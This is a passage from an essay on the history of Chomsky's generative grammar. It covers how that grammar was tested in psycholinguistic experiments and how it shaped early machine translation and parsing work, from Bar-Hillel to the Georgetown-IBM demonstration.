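Chomsky compared this to a proof, with "sentence" as the axiom and the rewriting rules as rules of inference. Pullum traces the method to the logician Emil Post, who had formalized proofs as operations on strings. Chomsky (1959), in *On certain formal properties of grammars*, referred to Post for his use of the word "generate", so Pullum's complaint that Chomsky never cited Post is too strong. In that paper Chomsky also ranked types of grammar by how many languages they can generate. Turing machines, which can carry out any computation, can generate the most, followed by two types of phrase-structure grammar and then finite-state machines.

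The gain in power comes from symbols such as "noun phrase", which are not words of English and never appear in a finished sentence. A behaviourist's record of every word a person said would therefore not contain these symbols. If the best description of English requires such symbols, linguists have a reason to believe in something they cannot observe directly, much as physicists do.

Mirror-image languages are easy for phrase-structure rules, and Chomsky wrote that he did not know whether English was beyond them. His complaint was that they make the grammar needlessly complicated. In "the man ___ the book", the gap can hold "took", "has taken", "has been taking", "will be taking" and many other forms, but not "has taking". Chomsky covered them with one formula. The auxiliary consists of a tense, then optionally a word like "will" or "can", then optionally "have" plus the ending -en, then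 optionally "be" plus the ending -ing. Two tenses and three independent options give sixteen forms. One choice leads to this string:

the man + past + have + -en + be + -ing + take + the book

A further rule moves each ending to the end of the verb that follows it. The past tense attaches to "have" to give "had", -en attaches to "be" to give "been", and -ing attaches to "take" to give "taking", so the result is "the man had been taking the book". No phrase-structure rule can do this, because the rule reorders symbols and applying it requires knowing that "take" is a verb, which only earlier lines of the derivation show.

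Passive sentences led Chomsky to the same conclusion. English allows "the food is eaten by the man" but not "the man is eaten the food", and "John is eating" but not "John is occurred". A phrase-structure grammar would have to list these restrictions separately. Chomsky replaced them with one transformation:

- from: noun phrase 1 + auxiliary + verb + noun phrase 2
- to: noun phrase 2 + auxiliary + be + -en + verb + by + noun phrase 1

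The passive rule turns "the man + past + eat + the food" into "the food + past + be + -en + eat + by + the man", which becomes "the food was eaten by the man" once the endings have moved. The rule cannot produce "John is occurred", because "occur" has no second noun phrase to move to the front.

Transformations can also apply to each other's results, so a question rule turns the passive sentence into "was the food eaten by the man?" In Chomsky's third model, a language has a small, possibly finite kernel of simple, active statements, and transformations build everything else from it. Up to this point, he had argued for transformations on the grounds that they made the grammar shorter. Pullum thinks the arguments that transformations are necessary are weak.

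### Ambiguity as evidence about speakers

The paper's last section introduces another kind of evidence. Chomsky argued that if a grammar is to help explain how people understand a language, it should give more than one analysis to a sentence that people understand in more than one way. The simplest grammar that produces the right sentences must yield the extra analysis automatically, without the linguist adding it to account for the ambiguity.

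Chomsky's first case was "they are flying planes". The rules needed for sentences such as "they are flying a plane" and "flying planes are noisy" also give this sentence two syntax trees. In one, "flying planes" is a noun phrase, and the speaker may be pointing at specks on the horizon. In the other, "are flying" is the verb, and the speaker is talking about pilots. A finite-state machine could also produce the sentence by two different paths, but a linguist who only needed it to produce the right word strings would have no reason to include both.

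"The shooting of the hunters" is ambiguous, because the hunters may be shooting or someone may be shooting them. In "the growling of lions", the lions can only be growling, and in "the raising of flowers", someone can only be raising the flowers. Phrase structure analyzes all three the same way, as "the", a verb with -ing, "of" and a noun phrase. Chomsky instead derived such phrases from kernel sentences by two transformations. One turns "lions growl" into "the growling of lions", and the other turns "they raise flowers" into "the raising of flowers". English has both "hunters shoot" and "they shoot the hunters", so the ambiguous phrase has two possible origins. It has neither "they growl lions" nor "flowers raise", so the other phrases have one each.

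This is the best argument in the paper for the evidence claim. Chomsky had mostly justified transformations by their economy, but here they predicted something about people that he had not built into them. But people could make these judgements without carrying out the transformations. A mental dictionary that lists "shoot" as a verb with or without an object, "growl" as one without and "raise" as one with would predict the same three judgements. The general principle also needs a restriction, because "he walked to the bank" is ambiguous but has only one tree.

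In 1956 Chomsky concluded from these cases that if transformations mostly preserve meaning, then explaining how people understand a complicated sentence is partly a matter of explaining how they understand its underlying kernel sentences.

### From "some insight" to "obviously"

B. F. Skinner, a prominent behaviourist, tried in *Verbal Behavior* (1957) to explain speech by the same principles of stimulus, response and reinforcement that he had studied in rats and pigeons. In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, Chomsky (1959) objected that these terms lose their experimental meaning outside the laboratory. One of Skinner's techniques for evoking the response "pencil" was to tell the subject, "Please say pencil", and Chomsky remarked that holding a gun to the subject's head would presumably also make the response more likely.

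Chomsky made his positive argument at the end of the review. People constantly meet new sentences, recognize them as sentences and understand them. According to Chomsky, no simple notion of similarity to familiar sentences can account for this, so calling it "generalization" explains nothing. He argued that people recognize a new sentence because it follows from a grammar they have "somehow and in some form internalized". A child who learns a language has "in some sense" constructed that grammar, and all normal children do so remarkably fast. Chomsky suggested that human beings must be specially designed for the task, with an ability "of unknown character and complexity".

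Pullum writes that Chomsky made no proposals about innate universal grammar in the 1950s. This passage comes close to one, although it leaves open what is innate and whether it is specific to language.

Chomsky argues by elimination in the review, so his conclusion is only as strong as his list of alternatives. He was right that word-by-word resemblance cannot explain how people recognize "colorless green ideas sleep furiously". But he dismissed every simple kind of similarity, including statistical similarity and shared grammatical frames, and Pereira's model later recognized that sentence using a kind of statistical similarity between words.

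The review also contains a rough theory of performance. A grammar has obligatory rules and optional ones, such as the passive. Chomsky wrote that the speaker must select a compatible set of optional rules, and the listener must determine which ones the speaker chose. Taken literally, this means people use the linguist's rules when they talk and listen.

In *Finitary Models of Language Users* (1963), Miller and Chomsky returned to the n-gram model as a theory of the speaker. They conceded that its failure as a grammar did not rule it out, because people also have limited memories and cannot produce all and only the grammatical sentences. The fair test was whether the model had the same limitations as a person. They objected to how much a speaker would have to learn. In an ordinary sentence that begins "The people who called" and ends "are from California", the seventeenth word, "are", must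 agree with the second, "people", so the model must track at least the 15 preceding words to capture the agreement. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, this would mean estimating 1,000^15, or 10^45, probabilities.

They then made the task much easier by supposing that the child learns sequences of word categories instead of words, and that on average only four categories can follow at any point. This reduces the count to 4^15, or about 10^9. They put the length of childhood at 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, so the child would have to learn ten values every second. The child would also have to hear several examples of each.

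This argument rules out a child who learns by filling in a table, but not statistical learning in general, because the huge number comes from giving each sequence its own entry. Pereira's hidden classes reduce the count by sharing information between words, though his model ignores everything but the previous word. In 1963 no one had a statistical learner that could handle dependencies across 15 words with few values to estimate.

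Elsewhere in the chapter, Miller and Chomsky treated the evidence claim as settled. They explained Shannon's guessing experiments by saying that native speakers do not know all the probabilities of English but "do know the syntactic and semantic rules which lead to those probabilities". Shannon had concluded the opposite from the same experiments, that speakers have an enormous implicit knowledge of statistics.

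Chomsky dropped the qualifications in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), writing, "Obviously, every speaker of a language has mastered and internalized a generative grammar." By "generative" he meant that the rules are fully explicit, so the reader does not have to fill in any gaps. He called linguistic theory "mentalistic" because it tries to discover a mental reality underlying behaviour. In his view, observed speech may be evidence about that reality, but it is not what linguistics studies. Like a child learning the language, the linguist must work out the underlying rules from imperfect speech.

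Between 1959 and 1965, Chomsky became more certain that the rules are in the mind but less specific about how the mind uses them. In 1959 he described speakers as selecting optional rules and listeners as recovering them. By 1965 he insisted that a grammar is not a model of the speaker or the listener.

### Which grammar is in the head?

A rule can describe a person's behaviour without the person knowing the rule, just as the law of falling bodies describes a falling stone. A foreign student who recites a rule of English and then applies it, by contrast, is guided by the rule. In the early 1970s the philosopher W. V. Quine argued that Chomsky needed a third possibility, in which native speakers follow rules they cannot state, and that it was unclear what evidence could establish it.

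The difficulty is that different grammars can produce exactly the same sentences. One linguist may divide "the dog chased the cat" into "the dog" and "chased the cat". Another may divide it into "the dog chased" and "the cat", with these rules:

- sentence → opening + noun phrase
- opening → noun phrase + verb

With the same vocabulary, both grammars produce the same four sentences. Quine considered them equally good because each correctly separates sentences from non-sentences. On Chomsky's view, at most one can be the grammar in English speakers' minds. Slezak (2007) calls Quine's point the most persistent objection to the psychological reality of grammars, and lists Stephen Stich, John Searle and Michael Devitt among the philosophers who have repeated it.

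Chomsky's reply, which he developed in later books, was that linguists are no worse off than other scientists. In every science, more than one theory fits the data collected so far. Physicists studying the inside of the sun respond by looking for more data, not by concluding that there is no truth about it. Similarly, even if two computer programs give the same output for every input, there is still a fact about which one a particular machine is running.

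Linguists have more data than lists of acceptable strings. Speakers can say "the dog chased the cat, and the fox did so too", where "did so" replaces "chased the cat", which is a phrase in the first grammar but not in the second. Ambiguities provide the same kind of evidence. Other languages provide evidence too. Chomsky had explained in 1956 that the clear cases in one language are a weak test of its grammar but a strong test of a general theory that has to select the right grammar for every language by one fixed method. If children everywhere start with the same abilities, facts about Japanese can count against a grammar of English.

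This answers Quine's suggestion that there is nothing to be right or wrong about, but it does not show that linguists have found the right grammar, or that people have a separate mental grammar at all. Sells and colleagues point out that memory and parsing habits affect judgements about sentences as much as they affect any other behaviour. They say generative linguists have never justified the assumption that these judgements give especially direct access to an internal grammar. They add that the best system for processing language might not have a distinct part identifiable as its grammar.

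Measuring how long people take to process different sentences might help to choose between two grammars that classify the same strings as grammatical. But a grammar predicts those times only when combined with an assumption about how people use it, and Chomsky had deliberately left that assumption out of the grammar.

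## Did experiments find grammar rules at work in people?

Chomsky had not said how people use the rules of a grammar, so psychologists who wanted to test one by timing people had to make an assumption about this. The simplest was that listeners undo, one at a time, the transformations that the grammar uses to build a sentence. "The cat was chased by the dog" has one more transformation than "the dog chased the cat", and "the cat was not chased by the dog" has two more. If undoing each transformation takes time, the passive sentence should take longer to understand than the active one, and the negative passive should take longer still.

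Fodor, Bever and Garrett (1968), in *The Development of Psychological Models for Speech Recognition*, called this prediction the derivational theory of complexity. In its strongest form, the theory is that the number of rules in a sentence's derivation measures how hard the sentence is, so two sentences with the same number should be equally hard. Cheung and Kemper (1992) describe it as the best-known attempt to measure sentence complexity.

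### Miller's matching experiments

George Miller invited Chomsky to the Center for Cognitive Studies, which Miller and Jerome Bruner founded at Harvard in 1960. The Harvard Psychology Department's profile *George Armitage Miller* credits Miller with the first experiments to test Chomsky's theory as a model of how people process language.

Miller began with a pencil-and-paper test. He combined three subjects (Jane, Joe, John), two verbs (liked, warned) and three objects, such as "the old woman", into 18 simple sentences. Volunteers matched each sentence in one column with its counterpart in another, for example "Jane liked the old woman" with "the old woman was liked by Jane". Miller subtracted the time they needed to find identical sentences in a scrambled list, and treated the remainder as the time they took to transform the sentence.

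Miller and McKean (1964), in *A chronometric study of some relations between sentences*, separated the transforming from the searching. A volunteer looked at one sentence, worked out the required form mentally, and then pressed a button that stopped the clock and lit up the list of answers. These are the extra times in both versions, in seconds, with the number of words that a person must add or remove to make the change:

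| Change, in either direction | Paper | Button | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| active – negative | 1.13 | 0.40 | 2 |
| passive – negative passive | 1.66 | 0.42 | 1 |
| active – passive | 1.43 | 0.81 | 2 |
| negative – negative passive | 1.87 | 1.01 | 3 |
| active – negative passive | 2.74 | 1.24 | 3 |
| negative – passive | 3.50 | 1.82 | 4 |

With the button, a negative change took 0.41 seconds on average and a passive change took 0.91. Changes that required both averaged 1.53 seconds, a little more than the 1.32 seconds the two times add up to. This is roughly what the theory predicts.

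The word counts come from Schlesinger (1968), in *Sentence Structure and the Reading Process*, who used them to argue for a more mundane explanation. Apart from the two negative changes, where the times hardly differ, the slower changes tend to be those that alter more words, so volunteers may simply have been editing the words.

Fodor and colleagues raised the more damaging objection that Chomsky's grammar predicts the measured times worse the more literally one takes it. In that grammar, a transformation applies to an underlying structure, not to a finished sentence. Someone who starts from "Jane did not like the old woman" must therefore first undo the negative. Forming the plain passive then takes one more step, but forming the negative passive takes two, because the negative has to go back in. The negative passive should be slower, yet it took 1.01 seconds and the plain passive took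 1.82.

The early result that is hardest to dismiss came from a memory experiment by Savin and Perchonock, which avoided both problems. Volunteers heard a sentence followed by eight unrelated words, then repeated the sentence and as many of the words as they could. The number of words they recalled was meant to show how much memory the sentence left free. People recalled 5.27 words on average after simple active statements, between 4.3 and 4.8 after sentences with one transformation, and between 3.4 and 4.1 after sentences with two. Sentence length does not explain the drop, since people recalled fewer words after a question like "who has hit the ball?" than after the longer statement it came from.

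### Results that broke the pattern

In work published in 1966, Dan Slobin showed pictures to adults and to children from kindergarten to sixth grade, and timed how long they took to judge whether a spoken sentence matched the picture. They took longer to judge passive sentences than the corresponding active ones when the passives were reversible, like "the boy is being pushed by the girl", where either child could be doing the pushing. Schlesinger reports no significant difference for non-reversible passives, like "the pail is being carried by the boy".

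The grammar builds reversible and nonreversible passives with the same rule, so the theory can't explain why one kind is slow and the other fast. People know that boys carry pails and not the reverse, so they can work out who is carrying what without paying much attention to the grammar. Reversible passives may therefore be slow because the two people in them could be confused, rather than because of a transformation.

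Philip Gough tried to find out when listeners spend the extra time. If they spend it undoing transformations, he reasoned, they should have finished before they see a picture shown three seconds after the sentence ends. But passives and negatives were just as slow with the delay as without it. Gough noted that the theory could still be right if people held the sentence in memory and started undoing its transformations only when the picture appeared.

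Other sentences showed no sign of the predicted delay. Miller and McKean had also compared "Joe warned the boy" with "Joe had warned the boy", "Joe was warning the boy" and "Joe had been warning the boy", and the times did not add up as they had for negatives and passives. Even if phrase-structure rules introduce "had" and "was", Fodor and colleagues saw no reason why only transformations should take time, since both kinds of rule consist of the same elementary operations.

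They listed more cases in which an extra transformation did not make a sentence harder. "John phoned the girl up" was no harder than "John phoned up the girl", although it has an extra transformation. People took longer to recognize "John swims faster than Bob swims" than "John swims faster than Bob", although the shorter sentence deletes a verb and so is further from its underlying structure.

Their own experiments used nested sentences such as "the car the man the dog bit drove crashed". MIT students listened to each sentence and put it into their own words. They did better if the sentence kept its relative pronouns ("the car which the man whom the dog bit drove crashed"). This fits the derivational theory, because dropping a pronoun is a transformation. To test that explanation, the experimenters put an adjective before each of the first two nouns. In the grammar of the time, "the tired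 soldier" comes from "the soldier who is tired" by three transformations, so two adjectives add six. If deleting two pronouns made a sentence noticeably harder, six more transformations should have made it much harder still. The adjectives slightly helped students who heard the sentences and slightly hindered those who read them, but neither difference was reliable.

### The right trees but the wrong steps

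Fodor and colleagues concluded that there was plenty of evidence for the structures a grammar assigns to sentences, but very mixed evidence for the operations it uses to build them. They repeated this conclusion in a 1974 textbook, *The Psychology of Language*, and it became the standard view.

Some researchers proposed that listeners use shortcuts instead of transformations. A listener who hears a noun phrase, a relative pronoun and another noun phrase, as in "the man whom the dog", can guess that the dog is the subject of some verb and the man its object. The guess draws on knowledge of grammar, but it is not a rule for generating sentences. Listeners would also use what they know about the verb. "Discuss" takes a plain object, while "believe" can take an object or a whole clause, which leaves more possibilities open. *Some syntactic determinants of sentential complexity, II* reports that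 people were significantly worse at paraphrasing and unscrambling sentences with such flexible verbs.

In the early 1980s Robert Berwick and Amy Weinberg pointed out that the derivational theory assumes a mind that performs one operation at a time, with each taking noticeable time. A listener who could perform several at once might use a transformational grammar directly and show no delay. The assumed link between the grammar and processing time would then be wrong, even though the grammar itself was right.

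The logic is sound, but if a longer derivation need not take more time, Miller's timings were never good evidence for the grammar either. Chomsky's theory was also changing while psychologists tested it. By the mid-1960s negatives and passives had their own markers in the underlying structure, so the simple active sentence was no longer the common starting point that the first experiments had assumed. The 1960s experiments are much better evidence that the mind uses phrases and grammatical relations than that it uses any particular set of rules.

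### Clicks and brain rhythms

Some of the evidence for phrases came from mistakes people make in locating sounds. In 1960 Peter Ladefoged and Donald Broadbent found that people are bad at saying where in a recorded sentence they heard an added noise. Fodor and Bever based an experiment on this finding in 1965. Thirty-six people heard sentences in one ear and a click in the other, then wrote each sentence down and marked where they had heard the click. The experimenters placed clicks at the main boundary between phrases, such as the one between "whistled" and "were" in "the men who whistled were happy", and at various distances on either side. Listeners misplaced 80 per cent of the clicks, and 66 per cent of the errors were towards the boundary.

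Speakers often pause or change pitch at these boundaries, so the listeners might have been responding to sound. In 1966, Garrett, Bever and Fodor controlled for this by splicing the same recording of "hope of marrying Anna was surely impractical" onto two openings, "In her" and "Your". The main boundary falls before "Anna" with the first opening and after "Anna" with the second. Listeners' errors shifted with the boundary, even though the shared words were acoustically identical.

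Critics doubted that these were errors of hearing. In 1970 Arthur Reber and John Anderson told people to listen for very faint clicks in recordings that had none, and the listeners still tended to report clicks at major boundaries. Fodor and colleagues argued that people were not merely forgetting where the click was, because random word lists are harder to remember than sentences but produced smaller errors. That does not rule out guessing, since only sentences have boundaries where people would be inclined to place a guess. Either way, listeners must have noticed the boundary, but it remains unclear whether they used it while listening or only when answering.

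In 2016 Nai Ding and colleagues magnetically recorded brain activity while people listened to Chinese syllables played at a steady four per second, with no pauses or changes of pitch to mark phrases. Every two syllables made a phrase and every four made a sentence. Chinese speakers' brain activity had peaks at four, two and one cycles per second, matching the rates of syllables, phrases and sentences. English speakers who knew no Chinese had only the syllable peak.

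The result may not reflect the tree directly, because in sentences this regular, words of similar kinds also recur at fixed intervals. Stefan Frank and Jinbiao Yang showed in 2018 that a model with information about individual words, but none about phrases, could produce similar peaks. The recordings therefore show that the brain picks up regularities that are not in the sound, but not that it groups words into phrases to do so.

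Researchers also disagree about whether any part of the brain handles syntax alone, though experiments could show grammar rules at work in people even if no such region exists. In 2020 Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues used brain scans to compare responses to sentence structure and word meaning, and found no region in the language network that responded more strongly to structure. Angela Friederici and others still argue that a part of Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, specializes in combining words into phrases. Brain scans average the activity of many nerve cells, so they could miss separate cells for syntax and meaning that lie side by side.

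### The limits of memory

Victor Yngve used the tree in a different way in 1960. He supposed that a speaker builds a sentence from the top down and from left to right, and must remember every part already promised but not yet spoken. He called the number of such parts the *depth* at that word. In "the dog chased the cat", a speaker who splits the sentence into noun phrase and verb phrase has to keep the verb phrase for later. Splitting the noun phrase into article and noun adds a second item to remember. The full count is:

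| Word spoken | Still to come | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| the | noun, verb phrase | 2 |
| dog | verb phrase | 1 |
| chased | noun phrase | 1 |
| the | noun | 1 |
| cat | nothing | 0 |

Adding clauses at the end ("the cat that caught the rat that ate the cheese") never takes the depth above 2, but each possessor added at the front increases it by postponing one more noun, as in "my friend's sister's dog's collar". Yngve thought that speakers could hold only about seven items in short-term memory, in line with Miller's work, and that languages had developed ways of staying within this limit.

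In *Finitary Models of Language Users*, Miller and Chomsky asked why a language should suit speakers at the expense of listeners. A listener who assembles phrases from the words up would instead struggle with structures that branch to the right. Japanese and Turkish branch mostly to the left, yet their speakers manage. The deep sentences that people cannot follow also tend to have clauses nested in the middle, which would strain any small memory, whatever order the phrases were assembled in. Supporting Yngve would require sentences that are unintelligible purely because they branch to the left, and these are hard to find.

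In 1964, Miller and Stephen Isard asked students to memorize 22-word sentences with up to four relative clauses, each nested inside the last. The students recalled the sentences less well as the nesting deepened. Miller and Isard suggested that a listener interprets a clause with a mental routine that can pause for other work, but can't resume correctly if it was interrupted by another run of itself. This would explain why a clause nested inside a similar clause is harder to understand than one nested just as deeply inside a different kind of structure.

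Nested clauses are also rare, so people may find them hard only because they lack practice. But Grodner and Gibson (2005) measured comprehension difficulties that accounts based purely on experience do not easily explain. They attribute these difficulties to a memory bottleneck, which arises because words come one after another while the relations between them form a hierarchy.

### What predictability explains

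The modern version of the practice account uses language models. A word's *surprisal* is the negative logarithm of its probability given the words before it. With base-2 logarithms, a word with a one-in-two chance has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a one-in-1,024 chance has a surprisal of 10 bits. In ordinary text, reading time rises roughly in proportion to surprisal, so each halving of a word's probability adds about the same delay. A system that has only learned to predict text can therefore account for some of the differences in reading time between words, without counting transformations.

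Like the probabilities in Pereira's model, however, surprisal does not test grammar. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "the key to the cabinets are on the table", a mistake so common that it is probably likelier than many long, correct sentences. Language models usually give the correct sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical incorrect one, but their probabilities are a poor guide to which sentences are grammatical when the sentences are unrelated. A model can also predict reading times well without reading as people do. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (Suzuki and Sugawara, 2026) argues that to explain human processing, a model would have to predict behaviour broadly from the kind of input people get, and its inner workings would have to correspond to the brain's. The paper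 argues that current models fall short of both requirements.

Predictability most clearly fails to explain reading times when sentences mislead the reader. In "the boy sent the parcel smiled", most people take "sent" as the main verb and have to start again at "smiled", when they realize that someone sent the boy the parcel. In 2024 Kuan-Jung Huang and colleagues published reading times from 2,000 people for several kinds of misleading sentence. They used ordinary sentences to estimate how much each unit of surprisal slows reading, then used surprisal from two language models to predict the delays in the misleading sentences. The real delays were far longer, and the models also failed to predict which kinds of sentence would be hardest.

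Both models were small by today's standards, but using a larger one might not help, because larger models have often matched human reading times less well. The extra reading time the models failed to predict fits a reader who settles on one structure and then has to replace it, rather than one who keeps all the possible structures open and adjusts their probabilities.

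## How did the claim shape machine translation and parsing?

Machine translation was the first serious test of the engineering claim that a machine needs an explicit grammar written by people. The people who started this work, several years before Chomsky's 1956 paper, hoped to manage without a grammar.

In July 1949 Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation sent about 200 acquaintances a memorandum proposing that computers could translate. He suggested treating a Russian article as English "coded in some strange symbols" and decoding it using Shannon's statistics. Hutchins's history *The precursors and the pioneers* points out that this confuses deciphering with translating. When British codebreakers solved a German cipher in the war, they got a message in German, which somebody still had to translate. Weaver had higher hopes for another idea. He compared languages to towers whose inhabitants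 shout to each other, although the towers share a basement where they could talk easily. He thought a translator should go down to this common base, a "real but as yet undiscovered universal language".

Andrew Booth, who built computers in London, and Richard Richens, who edited a journal of plant-breeding abstracts, had already tried a much simpler method with punched cards. They split each word into a stem and an ending and looked up both. The French sentence opening "Il n'est pas étonnant de constater" came out as "v not is not/step astonish v of establish". The v marks a piece of French with no translation, and the slash separates alternatives, because "pas" can mean "not" or "step".

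### The 1952 conference

In 1951 MIT gave Yehoshua Bar-Hillel the first full-time post in machine translation. In *The Present State of Research on Mechanical Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1951) calculated how many possible translations the word-for-word method would leave to a human editor. If every German word has just two English equivalents, a sentence of 25 words has 2^25, or more than 33 million, possible translations. But he found that an editor who knew only English could choose quite easily once the words were in English order and free of grammatical ambiguities. He concluded that the machine should analyse the syntax and a person should choose the meanings.

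Eighteen people discussed machine translation at the conference Yehoshua Bar-Hillel organized at MIT from 17 to 20 June 1952. Erwin Reifler, a specialist in Chinese, wanted an editor to mark up the original text before the machine received it. He also proposed a new spelling for all languages that would capitalize the first letter of nouns, the second letter of main verbs and the third letter of adjectives. Stuart Dodd, who ran a public opinion laboratory, recommended a regularized English with sentences like "I will send he to she". Both proposals would have moved grammatical work from the machine to people. Hutchins notes in *Looking back to 1952* that nobody there expected fully automatic translation of near-human quality.

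Some participants hoped for a universal grammar, a set of categories that would let one analysis of a text serve for translation into many languages. Bar-Hillel thought logic and Harris's linguistics might supply it. Reifler was willing to invent part of it, and proposed equating the Mandarin particle "ti" with the English ending "-ing" so that a machine could produce "he walk-ing quick", which is bad English but intelligible. This universal grammar was a tool for translators, whereas Chomsky's later one was a theory of what children bring to learning a language.

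The participants disagreed about statistics. Victor Oswald, a Germanist, had collected the technical nouns from a series of German articles on brain surgery. After four articles, his list covered about 80 per cent of the technical nouns in each new one. This suggested that a short glossary with one meaning per word might be very useful in a narrow field. William Bull, who worked on Spanish, replied that few fields are narrow enough. Bar-Hillel objected more generally that a store of 10,000 well-chosen words would cover over 90 per cent of an average text, but the missing words would be the rare ones, which are the hardest to guess and carry the most information. Even so, according to Hutchins, the participants as a group wanted more statistical studies of language because traditional grammars had not given them what they needed.

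### Symbols that cancel

Bar-Hillel contributed a method he called operational syntax. Linguists described how to build sentences, but a translating machine starts with a finished sentence and has to take it apart. In *Some Linguistic Problems Connected with Machine Translation* (1953), he compared this problem to chemistry, where a student may know the properties of every substance and still not know how to find out what is in a test tube. The student needs instructions for what to do first, and what to do next depending on the result.

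Bar-Hillel (1952), in *Operational Grammar*, adapted a notation by the Polish logician Kazimierz Ajdukiewicz in which each word's symbol specifies what it can combine with. There are two basic categories, n for names and noun-like phrases and s for sentences. In the version he used by 1959, "slept" has the symbol n\s, because it forms a sentence with an n on its left. "Little" has the symbol n/n, because it forms a larger n with an n on its right. The analysis of "little John slept" takes two steps:

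```
little    John    slept
 n/n       n       n\s
      n            n\s
            s
```

In the first step, the n after the slash cancels against the n of "John", much as the threes cancel in 2/3 × 3. In the second, the n of "little John" cancels against the n in n\s and leaves s, so the string is a sentence. A program that combined "John" and "slept" first would be left with n/n followed by s, which cannot combine, and would have to go back and try another order. The order that works also shows the phrases, because any group of words that reduces to a single symbol is a phrase.

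Most words have several symbols. For "John thought that Paul lied", Bar-Hillel listed four for "thought" and three for "that", which makes twelve combinations. Two of them reduce to s. In the obvious reading, "that" introduces the clause "Paul lied". In the other, "that" specifies which Paul John thought had lied. Bar-Hillel wanted the machine to print both analyses and let the editor strike out the wrong one.

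The engineers liked the method because the arithmetic was easy to program. In *The Conference on Mechanical Translation*, IBM engineer Reynolds (1954) calls the method completely new to the linguists present. The linguists were less sure about the labour involved. Bar-Hillel estimated that a good linguist with a few assistants could prepare a provisional system for English, German or Russian within a year or two. Oswald answered that he had given up his own work on German syntax because the problems multiplied after the first steps. Bull had spent eight years and about $25,000 on Spanish and reckoned he could deal with 60 per cent of it.

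The press sometimes misunderstood operational syntax. Time's *Translation Trouble* described it as something that writers of German would have to use to avoid confusing the machine. Its example was "Paul gibt Trunkenheit vor" ("Paul simulates drunkenness"), which a machine might translate as "Paul gives drunkenness before" because German splits the verb "vorgeben" and puts its first syllable at the end of the sentence.

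This kind of separation was a weakness of the method. Bar-Hillel (1959), in *Some Linguistic Obstacles to Machine Translation*, admitted that it could not handle "he gave it up", where "gave" and "up" belong together but only neighbours can cancel. He also worried about the number of combinations. With three symbols per word, a 30-word sentence has 3^30, or about 200 trillion. That figure exaggerates the difficulty, because a program can record each phrase it finds and reuse it. A 30-word sentence contains only 465 stretches of neighbouring words, and later parsers work through tables of these stretches. Separated verbs were a more serious problem, and Bar-Hillel now hoped to handle them with Chomsky's transformations, which could derive "he gave it up" from "he gave up it".

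This work did not depend on the claim that language structure is evidence of how minds work. Bar-Hillel regarded machine translation as a crucial test of the structural linguists' belief that they could describe a language completely without referring to meaning, because a machine that does not understand the text will halt at any step that requires understanding. The test concerned the language and the machine, so even a successful program would not have shown how people parse sentences. Bar-Hillel (1962) recalled that linguists and logicians had lived in "peaceful but uninspiring co-existence" until the idea of mechanical parsing caught on.

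### Two hundred and fifty words of Russian

Léon Dostert, who was not a computer specialist, arrived at the 1952 conference sceptical of machine translation but was persuaded by the end. *The Georgetown-IBM Experiment Demonstrated in January 1954* reports that he had been Eisenhower's personal interpreter during the war and had installed the simultaneous interpretation system for the Nuremberg trials. He proposed building a pilot machine to prove publicly that computer translation was practical, and arranged for Georgetown University to collaborate with IBM. Paul Garvin worked out the linguistic procedures, and Peter Sheridan programmed them for an IBM 701.

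On 7 January 1954 they demonstrated the program in New York. It was the first to translate on an actual computer, and the first implemented system to go beyond word-for-word replacement. It took Russian sentences without any mark-up and produced English that seemed fully intelligible. Chemical and Engineering News' *Electronic Brain Translates Russian* (1954) called it "an enormous step" and said that a typist with no knowledge of languages could operate the machine.

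The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar, and its makers carefully selected the sentences it translated. They could therefore make sure that the dictionary had a suitable translation for every word and that the six rules covered every construction. As a result, the demonstration did not show how many more rules an ordinary Russian article would require, or whether the rules would start to interfere with one another. Its makers acknowledged the limits, but the public and many scientists concluded that machine translation was feasible. Government funding followed, and a Soviet visitor who saw the program in 1954 started experiments in Moscow in January 1955.

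### Translating by way of structure

Victor Yngve took over from Bar-Hillel at MIT in 1953. At first he thought it reasonable to start from word-for-word translation and improve it. In one trial he translated the stems of the main words in a German mathematical text and left the endings and small words in German, which gave phrases like "Die CONVINCINGe CRITIQUE des CLASSICALen IDEA-OF-PROBABILITY". Readers who knew some German could follow the gist. The endings and small words carry most of the grammar, and he concluded that better translation would need syntactic analysis.

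His group's plan came to be known as syntactic transfer. The German sentence "den Hund hat die Katze gejagt" shows why it might help. Word for word, this is "the dog has the cat chased", which suggests that the dog did the chasing. A transfer program would work in three stages:

1. It analyses the German. The form "den" marks the dog as the object, so the cat must be the subject of "hat gejagt".
2. It replaces the German structure with a corresponding English one, consisting of a subject, a verb in the past tense and an object.
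3. It puts in the English words in English order and produces "the cat chased the dog".

The second stage deals with structures instead of individual sentences, so one rule can apply to any number of sentences. But the plan needs a grammar of each language and a set of correspondences between the two.

*Mechanical Translation*, MIT's progress report for 1956 by Yngve, Applegate and colleagues, lists Chomsky as one of the group's five members. It includes his short proof that English is not a finite-state language, with a note thanking the National Science Foundation and the Eastman Kodak Company for part of the funding. The machine translation project therefore helped pay for the theory of grammar, although the theory was of little immediate use to the project.

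In October 1956 MIT held the first international conference on machine translation. About 30 researchers came from the United States, Britain and Canada, and others sent papers from the Soviet Union. *The precursors and the pioneers* describes the field as split between groups that worked mainly on dictionaries and meaning and groups that worked mainly on syntax. Only MIT and Georgetown worked mainly on syntax, and many researchers found MIT's formal work too remote from practical translation. Five years later, at a conference near London, nearly all the papers were about syntax. Most groups now agreed that a translating machine needs a parser, but they used simpler grammars than Chomsky's, and MIT was still the only group to have adopted his ideas.

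Even Bar-Hillel, who called Chomsky's view of language revolutionary in 1958, thought MIT's commitment to it "premature". Nobody had written a reasonably complete transformational grammar of any language. Even a complete one would describe how to build sentences, so a translation program would have to run it backwards to analyze a sentence.

### Too many trees

The predictive analyser, which Ida Rhodes developed at the National Bureau of Standards, was one of the most widely studied parsers of the early 1960s. Anthony Oettinger's group at Harvard turned to it in 1960 after years of dictionary work. The program reads from left to right and keeps a list of the parts it predicts are still to come. For "the dog chased the cat", the list starts with a noun phrase and then a verb phrase. "The" can begin a noun phrase, so the program now predicts a noun and then a verb phrase. "Dog" is the noun,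 "chased" begins the verb phrase and adds another noun phrase to the list, and "the cat" supplies it. The sentence is complete if the list is empty when the words run out. Yngve used the same lists to measure depth.

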